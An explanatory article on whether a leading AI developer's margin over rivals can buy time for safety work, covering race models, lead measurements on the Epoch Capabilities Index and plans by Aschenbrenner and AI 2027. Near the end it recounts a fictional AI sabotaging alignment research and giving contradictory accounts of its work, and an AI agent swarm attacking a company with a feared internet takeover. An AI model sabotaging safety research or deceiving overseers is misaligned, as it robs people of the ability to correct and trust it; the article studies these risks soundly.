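# The leading AI developer's margin over its rivals as a safety buffer

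## What the argument claims

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or a state project that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. The leading developer's *lead*, or margin, is its distance from the runner-up, usually measured in months. If the lead is six months, the runner-up will have in six months roughly what the leader has today. Some people who work on AI risk hold that this distance matters more for safety than the number of developers. According to this view, which can be called the *margin argument*, a developer well ahead of its rivals can stop to test a system, or choose a slower and safer design, without losing first place to a less careful rival.

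The argument is mostly about systems that do not exist yet. It concerns the margin a developer has when it reaches a *critical capability*, the level of ability at which an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses it or because it acts in ways its makers did not intend. A company that leads by a year today could lead by only two weeks at that point.

### Why a close rival makes safety expensive

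Safety work takes time. Developers test a model for failures before release, change it and test again, and some of this work may have to wait until the system is nearly finished. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a hypothetical case in which designing, building and testing the controls takes six more months after the rest of the AI is fully functional. Making a system safe can also reduce its performance, and Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The extra time, money or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safe is usually called the *safety tax*.

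A developer with no rivals would lose only time by slowing down for safety. With a rival close behind, it could also lose business, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company which delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Bostrom worries that a team that stops for six months in a tight race may also lose the lead to a less careful team, and with it any influence over what happens next. That risk would deter even a developer that cared nothing for profit, since its caution protects nobody if someone else builds the dangerous system. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for *pacing*, which means slowing the growth of capability so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which studies when profit-seeking firms would pace themselves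 unprompted, describes the same obstacle: each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

If the leading developer is twelve months ahead and the safety work takes six, it can do all of that work and still finish six months before anyone else. The *safety buffer* is the part of the lead that a developer can give up in this way without a rival overtaking it, and giving it up is called *spending* the lead. The buffer can be smaller than the lead because the runner-up may speed up during the pause. If the runner-up learns from what the leader has already published or sold, for example, a twelve-month lead might cover only eight or nine months of safety work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the lead as a deadline, the number of months the leading lab has before a rival can overtake it, and applies that deadline at each intermediate milestone as well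 as the last one.

### The five premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Making a system safe costs its developer time or performance.
2. A developer that expects a rival to overtake it will not pay this cost, or will pay it in vain, because a less careful rival reaches the critical capability first.
3. A developer with a large enough lead can pay the cost and still arrive first.
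4. A developer with such a lead will choose to pay.
5. The time it buys reduces the risk of catastrophe.

Premises 1 to 3 are about how much time a developer could spend on safety without falling behind its rivals. Premise 4 is about whether it would spend that time on safety, and premise 5 is about whether doing so would help. People often offer evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another. For example, a measurement showing that a company is nine months ahead is evidence about how much time it has, but not about whether it will use those months for safety or whether they would do any good.

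The conclusion is only that, other things equal, a larger lead at the critical moment means less risk. It does not follow that a developer should try to gain a lead, because the attempt may push everyone to go faster, and then other things are not equal.

**Ability.** *Information Hazards in AI Races* assumes that actors must divide their resources between performance, which raises the chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. Miles Brundage, a researcher in AI policy, was less sure of this trade-off. In comments that appear in *Superintelligence 28* (2015), an online reading-group guide to a chapter by Bostrom, he pointed out that customers may reward careful companies, and that safety and capability may support each other if AI develops towards long and frequent interaction with people. Where he is right, safety work does not put a developer at a disadvantage,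 and the lead matters less. He is probably right about a good deal of everyday safety work, since customers also want a model that follows their instructions, but it is hard to see how his points apply to a six-month halt before release. The argument requires only that some safety work puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage.

The claim about developers that expect a rival to overtake them depends on their beliefs, which can be wrong. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites earlier modelling in which an actor that overestimates its rival puts too much into capability, making the risk higher than if everyone knew the true positions. A year's lead may therefore provide no safety buffer if the developer thinks it is only a month.

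The lead has to last long enough for the developer to use it for safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the case for dropping AI safety rules to win a race, and argues in particular that giving up safety for speed makes sense only if the lead endures, which it calls the durable lead assumption. The same condition applies to a developer that wants to give up speed for safety. A lead in time is also not enough if making a system safe weakens it, because the follower's unsafe model may then outperform the leader's safe one. Bostrom's answer is that a large coalition with a sizeable advantage in technology or computing power could have enough slack to get by for a while with AI that is less than maximally efficient.

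A lead removes one reason for a developer to avoid the safety tax, but it does not give the developer a reason to accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many possible harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to reduce them. This would be true even of a company with no competitors. But a developer whose system causes a global catastrophe would be caught in it too. *Superintelligence 28* makes this point in a note on Bostrom's race model. It says that if precautions had only drawbacks for developers, nobody would ever take them, with or without competition, but that in reality a winner who puts no effort into safety may take over a world that is worth nothing. Together, these points suggest that a secure leader would invest in some safety, though less than the rest of the world would want. How much less depends on how companies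 actually behave, which can't be determined by reasoning about incentives alone.

**Usefulness.** The bluntest rejection of the whole argument targets the claim that a lead would be useful. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that nobody understands the insides of AI systems well enough to make a superintelligence safe, so it makes no difference who builds one or how careful they mean to be. In the page's words, "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." Someone who accepts this can grant the claims about ability and will and still conclude that a lead of a few months is worthless, because learning to make a superintelligence safe would take far longer.

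Extra time makes AI safer only if the lab uses it for safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates two kinds of pause. In one, the lab stops both capability and safety research and uses all its computing power to serve customers. In the other, it stops only capability research and moves the freed computing power into safety research. Either pause uses up the lead, but only the second produces safety research. In the same paper, the regulator commits to a rule before knowing how productive safety research will be, which is roughly everyone's position. Months near the end may be worth more than earlier ones. According to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models, and a leader that pauses has the most capable model of all to work with.

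Even if the leader uses its six months to build a safe system, the runner-up may still build an unsafe one later. The lead reduces the risk, rather than just postponing it, only if the safe system's arrival changes what happens next. Bostrom suggests that a frontrunner might use its remaining lead to reach enough global coordination to prevent the launch of more efficient but less desirable AI. That would be a lot for a company to achieve in six months. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) offers a more modest version. It expects strong AI to eventually become about as common as computers, but a safe organisation that invests very heavily would get highly capable systems long before consumers do, and could use the interval for safety research. The paper calls the interval a double-edged sword because a small group can also use it to accumulate power.

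### Counting firms and measuring the margin

The obvious alternative to the margin argument is that fewer developers are safer, because more developers mean more chances that one of them is reckless. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* gives this view a formal basis for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In its model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe once it arrives.

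Two imaginary industries show where the views differ. The first has two companies that are exactly tied. The second has five companies, one of which is a year ahead of the other four. In both, the safety work takes six months, as in Bostrom's case.

In the two-company industry, whichever company stops to do the work arrives six months after the other. Each knows this, so neither stops unless it can trust the other to stop as well. In the five-company industry, the leader does the work and still arrives six months ahead, however careless the four followers are. The margin argument therefore favours the five-company industry, even though a count of firms would favour the other.

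The example favors the five-company industry. It gives the leader a year's margin, assumes that the leader wants to spend half of it on safety, and ends when the leader finishes its system, while four careless companies are still building theirs. If the leader's safe system does nothing to restrain them, the five-company industry will end up with more unsafe systems than the two-company industry could ever produce. Two companies can also reach a deal more easily than five.

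The two views are closer than they appear in the example, and Bostrom uses both. He writes that if the pool of competitors with near state-of-the-art capabilities is large enough, it will probably contain at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and that a larger pool is harder to coordinate. He counts only the developers close enough to overtake. Each company in the two-company industry has such a rival, but the leader in the five-company industry has none. On this reading, the number of firms does matter, but only among those close enough to benefit from a pause.

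### Where the argument comes from

Bostrom set out the main idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that a race dynamic exists when one project fears that another will overtake it. The fear alone is enough. For example, he thought the Allies would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly had they not wrongly believed that Germany might be close. He listed several factors that affect how far competitors put speed before safety, starting with the closeness of the race, ahead of the number of competitors. Drawing on a formal race model he had built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, he remarked that a project that knows it is ahead also knows it has some margin for extra precautions, while one that knows it is behind has a reason to cut them.

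In the same book, Bostrom also imagines a frontrunner with a six-month lead in whole brain emulation, the copying of human minds into software. If the first emulations were patient, cared about safety and ran 100,000 times faster than a biological brain, they could do fifty thousand years of thinking about how to build safe AI before competing emulations appeared. The number is fanciful, but the example shows that the value of a month's lead depends on how much safety work can be done in that month.

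Bostrom's 2017 paper applied the idea to the question of whether AI developers should publish their code and methods. He was concerned that if everyone has the same algorithms, the last stage of the race becomes tighter, which takes away the options of pausing and of accepting a safer but weaker system. Others have since applied the reasoning to countries. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), claims that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", referring to the democracies' lead over China. That differs from one company's lead over the next, since both companies may well be in the same country.

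OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, was the first well-known attempt by a developer to act on the worry. In it, OpenAI says it is concerned about late AGI development becoming a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". The company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

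The clause applies when OpenAI is behind. OpenAI promises to stop competing closely with a careful leader, which would reduce the pressure on that leader to hurry and immediately widen its margin. The clause does not commit OpenAI to using up a lead of its own, whereas Anthropic later made a commitment that depends on its being at the front. The value of OpenAI's promise depends on who decides whether another project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and the Charter leaves that judgement to OpenAI. The Charter also says that OpenAI must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective, so it commits the company to competing at the front of the race it is concerned about.

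*Planning for AGI and beyond* still cites the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. *Our principles*, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman published in April 2026, is vaguer, and neither repeats the promise nor withdraws it. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure they have solved serious safety problems before it goes further. That would be a pause by agreement, which wouldn't require any developer to be ahead.

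## How a lead is measured, and how large it is now

People commonly measure the distance between two AI developers in months, in points on a capability index, or as a ratio of computing power. The same two companies can be close on one measure and far apart on another.

Nobody can measure a lead in months until the follower has caught up, so any figure for a current lead is a forecast. A gap in index points can be measured as soon as both models have scores. If one scores 160 and the other 155, the gap is five points regardless of when the models came out, but converting it to months requires a guess about how fast the follower will gain those points.

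A company with more chips can run bigger training runs and more experiments. The ratio of two companies' computing power is therefore useful for guessing who will be ahead next year, but it is a poor guide to who is ahead now. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about seven and a half times as much computing power as OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it labels its estimates for both models as speculative. The two models came out a month apart in the summer of 2025, and GPT-5 scored slightly higher on Epoch's index. Six months later the Chinese company Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 with less than a tenth of its training compute. There is also no obvious way to convert a ratio of computing power into a lead in months. About seven times as much AI computing power has gone to the United States as to China since 2022, according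 to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, while Epoch AI puts the average gap between the two countries' best models since 2023 at seven months.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Many of the published figures on the size of the lead come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. Benchmarks are the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to test models. The ECI combines many of them because a single benchmark can't separate the best models once they all score close to 100%, and one that is hard enough for this year's models is too hard to be useful for testing those of three years ago.

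For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates a model's capability to the score it should get. In simplified form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise as capability grows. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch infers the difficulties from the scores of models tested on several benchmarks. If the same models score 90% on an old test and 20% on a new one, the new test must be harder, and a high score on it indicates greater capability.

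The scale is arbitrary: Epoch set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a ten-point jump is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate.

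A model that excels in one field may still get a low overall score, and developers can inflate their scores by training towards well-known benchmarks. Google DeepMind, one of the ranked companies, funded the paper behind the method, and some of its safety researchers worked on the paper, though Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product.

### From points to months

Epoch AI finds that the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 165. At 14 points a year, OpenAI's two-point lead equals about 1.7 months of progress.

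However, Anthropic's model came out two days before the other. That gap reflects only when each company chose to publish. The 1.7 months is an estimate of how long Anthropic would need to gain two points if it improved at the frontier's average rate, but a company's score stays flat between releases and then jumps, sometimes by several points.

The scores are also uncertain. For Claude Fable 5, which took first place in June 2026, Epoch's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to five and a half months of progress. The width of this interval makes a two-point gap between models look more doubtful than it is, because some of the uncertainty affects all models alike and cancels out when comparing two of them. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a new statistical method that gives the index better-justified error estimates and allows direct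 comparisons between models.

Scores can also change long after a release, because Epoch AI fits all its data together and new results for one model shift the others. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2.7 points in the data published with an Epoch analysis in May 2026, but by 7.1 points in the September data. At 14 points a year, OpenAI's lead over Google that spring was a little over two months by the May data and about six months by the September data. If a refit can change a gap by more than four points, a two-point lead is close to a tie.

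### How long first place lasts

Counting how long each model stayed at the top avoids the conversion. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, also from Epoch's count, that first place changed hands 17 times from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, until June 2026, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

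A model stays first for seven weeks, which would leave little time for safety work. But a company can stay first for longer by replacing its own model. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, OpenAI overtook itself in eight of the 17 changes. In the other nine, first place passed from one company to another. OpenAI held first place for about four-fifths of the period, including three stretches of six to seven months.

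OpenAI's lead could be small even during those long stretches. On 5 February 2026, during one of them, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 156.2, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.0. OpenAI then stayed first for another four months by releasing two more record-setting models. The margin argument is about a leader that slows down, so it depends on how long OpenAI would have stayed first without those two models.

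The same table gives a rough estimate of how long a lead lasts, based on the number of days between the release of each record-setting model since February 2024 and a different company's release of a higher-scoring one. The median is about three months, so a company that had stopped after setting a record would typically have kept first place for about that long. The shortest time is 16 days, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the longest is seven months, for OpenAI's o3. The estimate is shaky because tiny differences in score can change it substantially. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after less than three months, and counting that as a tie would cut o3's time by more than half. The estimate also assumes that rivals would have gone on exactly as they did if the leader had stopped.

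In November 2026 the gap at the top looked larger for a few days. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, seven points above GPT-6 Astra's September score. At the usual 14 points a year, that is a six-month lead. But Anthropic had trailed by two points ten weeks earlier, and OpenAI was about to replace GPT-6 Astra. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days, with GPT-6.2 Astra arriving eight days after Fable 5.2. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 displaced Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of a separate index run by Artificial Analysis.

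A model's ranking can also differ from its usefulness. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but finds it a step back in many practical ways, and mostly still uses an older Claude model. The lead among the top companies in late 2026 is probably between zero and a few months, and it is not obvious which company has it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

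An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best models are closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer's service. The gap between the two shows roughly how long a new capability stays with the few companies that first built it.

In its May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated this lag at four months on average. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. It resampled the benchmark scores many times, recomputed the index each time, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples.

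That rule favors the follower. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was eight points, which would take nearly seven months to close at 14 points a year. The same dataset therefore gives a lag of four, six or nearly seven months, depending on the definition. An earlier Epoch analysis, from October 2025, found a lag of three months and a gap of about seven points.

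Epoch thinks its figures may understate the true gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers train more for the public ones. Closed-model companies also don't always release their best models.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of older closed models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months before. AISI also had the models try to break into simulated company networks step by step. One of these networks has 32 steps and would take a human expert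 about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of a weaker closed model that was seven months older.

AISI's overall estimate is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it had only a few. It may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. The tests measured only hacking ability.

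Every lag of this kind gives the age of the closed model that the follower has just matched, but the follower may need longer to match the newest one. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in April 2026, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, makes the same distinction with scores from the Artificial Analysis index. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but that it was still well below the strongest closed American models.

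Later figures are at the upper end of the range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models lagged by about seven months on a visual reasoning test in September 2026, and by six to seven months in hacking ability in October, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. These figures don't show that the gap has widened since the summer, because Epoch and AISI use different tests.

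### The lead that nobody can see

All these figures describe released models, but a developer's real position also depends on what it has not released. One developer can lead on released models while a rival has a stronger model still unreleased. According to Epoch AI's records, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Google took first place on the index with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March and held it for 16 days, until o3 was released and overtook it.

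Similarly, the index has OpenAI in first place from late April to early June 2026, but Anthropic had already built Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI notes that selected partners had access to the model before its public release. Epoch's September table does not include it. On 7 November, Linford (2026) reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 conjecture in quantum computing. A public index cannot include such a model until someone tests it on enough benchmarks.

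Each developer therefore has to guess its own lead. It knows its own unreleased models but sees only what its rivals have released, so if it compares the two, it will overestimate its lead. A leader that makes this mistake might begin a six-month pause with a three-month lead. If it assumes that its rivals are hiding something just as good, it may underestimate its lead. OpenAI has suggested one measure that could help. According to thezvi, it published the perplexity of its base models over time, which is how poorly they predict text before further training. If all the leading companies did this on the same text, each would have a better idea of where the others stood, and a company in second place would also learn how much faster it needed to go to catch up.

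We could measure today's lead perfectly and still not know how large the lead will be when a developer reaches a critical capability. The company in first place changed nine times in a little over two years, so today's leader may not be the leader then. If the critical capability is specific to one field, such as hacking or biology, the lead in that field is the one that matters, and a company could be months ahead there while level with a rival on the general index.

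### When progress speeds up

At 14 points a year, a three-month lead equals 3.5 points. If progress doubles to 28 points a year, it equals 7. As a rough rule, METR's time horizon doubles with every five points, so the leader's model could handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as the follower's at the slower pace and about 2.6 times as long at the faster one. A three-month pause by the leader would use up the whole lead at either pace. But the gap in ability is much larger at the faster pace, so it matters more which developer is careful.

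The opposite happens if the gap stays the same in points. A follower that is 3.5 points behind needs three months to close the gap at 14 points a year, but only six weeks at 28. Something like this has already happened once. Before reasoning models, the record on the index rose by about 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so a year's lead was worth about 6 points. At the current pace a follower gains that much in five months. GPT-4's year at the top and the much shorter leads since then are therefore not as different in capability as they are in time. (Epoch AI had earlier put the change at about 8 to 15 points a year and dated it to April 2024.)

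A second speed-up may have begun. Linford reports that evaluators found Anthropic's pace had doubled, and Fable 5.2 scored 174, six points above Epoch's trend line for that week. But one model is weak evidence, and its score was roughly at the upper limit of Epoch's 90% prediction range for the next record, so it may still fit the old trend.

The arithmetic so far has assumed that all developers speed up together, but they may not, particularly if recursive self-improvement most helps the company with the best model. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and doubles its pace to 28 points a year while the follower continues at 14. After six months the gap has grown from 3.5 points to 10.5, and the follower needs another nine months to reach the level the leader has by then.

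## How a lead can pay for safety work

A developer can give up some of its lead for safety by holding back a finished system for testing, by moving researchers and chips off capability work, or by releasing a weaker model than it could have. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on an online forum about AI risk, describes two extremes. With "No Tax", making a system safe doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unsafe one. With "Max Tax", making it safe eliminates all of its performance. Real systems presumably fall in between, and how much safety work a lead allows depends on whether that work requires delay, diverted resources or weaker performance.

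### What developers give up

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) gives the most useful breakdown. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI, and many of his examples concern InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

The most visible burden of safety work is a one-off delay. Leike calls this the time-to-deployment tax, meaning the time between having a raw trained model and having one aligned enough to release. OpenAI needed about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse much of the data and code.

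The development tax is the cost of the safety work: researchers, computing power, and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT is 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. Good researchers and chips are scarce even for a company with plenty of money, so a company that moves a fifth of them to safety will probably build its next few models more slowly.

The performance tax is the capability or usefulness a product loses when its model is aligned. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computing power the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model has to write two answers every time and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing power, so the tax is 100%.

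A lead measured in months can cover a delay or a slower pace, since both use up time. It helps less if safety work makes the product weaker, because customers compare the models available when they buy. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. He mentions OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he adds that the products differed in other ways. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* draws a similar distinction between methods that are late, expensive or weak. It rates training advanced AI systems to have human values as slow to get working but very competitive on performance. A method like that suits a developer with a long lead, which can absorb a delay more easily than a loss of performance.

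The tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size, and human raters on average preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That is good evidence for Brundage's point that customers reward some safety work. But the work took nine months the first time, and the reward came only afterwards. Leike also warns that the three-month figure won't last, because the same techniques will eventually stop working on more capable models, particularly on tasks that people struggle to check. It seems safe to say that making advanced systems safe will take time, but it is much less clear that it will make them worse products.

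A developer can accept a far larger performance tax on a system used only for safety research. Leike considers a case in which automated alignment work would cost 1% of the development budget. If making the research system safe raises that cost by 1,000%, the total is only 11% of the budget. He thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable in some cases. Bostrom's safe AI, which runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, would be hard to sell but might be worth using for research.

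### A six-month lead, spent

Suppose the leader is 18 months from the critical capability at full speed, and its rival is 24 months away. The leader runs 20% slower so that some of its staff and chips can go to safety. Each month now brings 0.8 months of progress, so the leader arrives after 18 / 0.8 = 22.5 months, 1.5 months ahead of its rival. It then holds the finished system back for two months of testing, until month 24.5, about two weeks after the rival reaches the same capability.

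In general, a developer that needs T months at full speed, slows down by a fraction s and then holds its system for h months arrives after

T / (1 − s) + h

months. The slowdown in the example costs 4.5 months and the hold costs two. The leader could afford either one, but not both. If it insists on the two-month hold, it can slow down by about 18% at most, and even with no hold it has to stay under 25%.

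Safety measures that weaken the product can also use up the lead. Suppose the leader skips the hold, but its safety measures lower the system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by two points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the leader would need about 1.7 months to regain them, which is longer than its 1.5-month lead.

The example assumes that the rival's pace does not depend on the leader's. If the rival gets many of its ideas from the leader, it may slow down too, so the six-month lead allows more safety work. But a rival that sees the slowdown as its chance could raise money or hire people and arrive well before month 24. The example also assumes that the leader knows when its rival will arrive. If the rival is only 21 months away and the leader runs 20% slower, the rival will arrive first. Because of this uncertainty, a sensible leader would keep some of its lead in reserve.

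Whatever the leader does, someone has the critical capability by month 24. Using the lead for safety work can make the first such system safer, but it gives governments and everyone else at most six extra months to prepare.

### Early months and late months

The leader in the example slows down evenly, so most of the time it gains comes long before the dangerous system exists. It could instead run at full speed for 15 months and then spend 7.5 months on the last three months' worth of progress. It would still arrive after 22.5 months, but it would have 7.5 months to study systems close to the critical capability, rather than the 3.75 months that an even slowdown allows.

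The argument for saving a lead until late is that more advanced models give safety researchers more to study. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He says slowing down to work on their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise.

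The bacteria comparison is probably too strong. OpenAI's first attempt at making GPT-3 follow instructions took nine months, and later attempts took three because of that work. GPT-3 was much weaker than the models of 2023. Leike, who expects AI systems to eventually do much of the alignment research, wanted work toward that to start as early as possible. Early work can build tools and habits that shorten later work, even if it can't reveal how a much more capable system will fail. Amodei also runs one of the companies that a pause in 2023 would have stopped, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

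Saving the whole lead for the end is risky too, because the developer has to recognise when the end has come. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. That range spans six months, which is as long as the whole lead in the example. A developer that misjudges the date by that much could miss the point where it meant to slow down. A near-critical system is also dangerous to keep during testing, since a spy could steal it or the developer's staff could rely on it too much.

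### Aschenbrenner's healthy lead

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* most directly states a plan to use a lead for safety. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which recursive self-improvement quickly takes AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He wants the United States and its allies to enter that period with a "healthy lead" over China, say two years, so that they can "cash in" parts of it if safety requires. He suggests delaying for perhaps six months in the middle of the explosion to get more assurance that the systems are safe, or using a large fraction of available computing power for alignment research. A two-year lead would still be 18 months after such a delay, but he writes that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety.

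He would also use whatever is left of the lead to bargain with China. Once it is clear that America will win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits of AI and a promise of noninterference if China accepts a set of safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime. He thinks a treaty between equals is "fanciful", because each side has too much reason to break it when a few months' advantage could be decisive.

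Aschenbrenner's plan requires a bigger lead than anyone has measured. Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best American and Chinese models since 2023 at seven months, and a six-month delay would use up nearly all of that. Aschenbrenner could answer that he was describing what America should aim for, and he does say that China will steal the lead unless the laboratories greatly improve their security.

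Aschenbrenner's own account of the stakes also makes it hard to believe that China would carry on at its old pace while America ran its safety tests. He argues that a lead in superintelligence of a year or more, possibly only months, would bring complete military dominance, perhaps even over a nuclear power, and he expects tremendous incentives to strike first. A country that believes it is about to lose its deterrent has a strong reason to sabotage the leader's data centres during the pause. Aschenbrenner's answer is the deal, but he would offer it only after the outcome is clear, and the pause may well have to come before then.

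Other critics doubt the timetable. Trent Kannegieter (2024), writing in *Lawfare*, called for more scrutiny of the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's claim that artificial general intelligence was imminent, possibly by 2027. If it arrives much later, America's lead at that point will matter more to the argument than its lead today.

### The slowdown in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose lead over the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months. By autumn 2027 OpenBrain depends on an AI system called Agent-4, and its safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research. The team wants to shelve Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that, with DeepCent so close behind, a slowdown would sacrifice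 America's lead. The story has two endings, and in one a committee of company and government officials votes 6 to 4 to slow down.

The researchers cut off Agent-4's copies from their shared memory. They question isolated copies about their past work, and the copies contradict one another. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside experts. Once the researchers have enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, they train a replacement, Safer-1, that has to reason in readable English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can see what it is planning. It is also much weaker, speeding up AI research 20-fold compared with Agent-4's 70-fold. The researchers use it as a test bed, and by January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is both transparent and aligned.

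The committee votes in October, and by December OpenBrain has lost its lead. The President then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50% and puts it back in front. By February, OpenBrain's newest model speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's, and American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40%. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned too, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it settles for an alignment method it expects to be quick.

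The two-month lead in the story, often taken as an example of using a lead for safety work, is not enough on its own. It lasts just long enough for the government to step in with a great many chips. The authors say this ending is not a recommendation, though they think slowing down was a better choice than racing. thezvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls it more of a "hail mary pass" than a strategy, since the authors make things turn out well to show that it is possible in theory.

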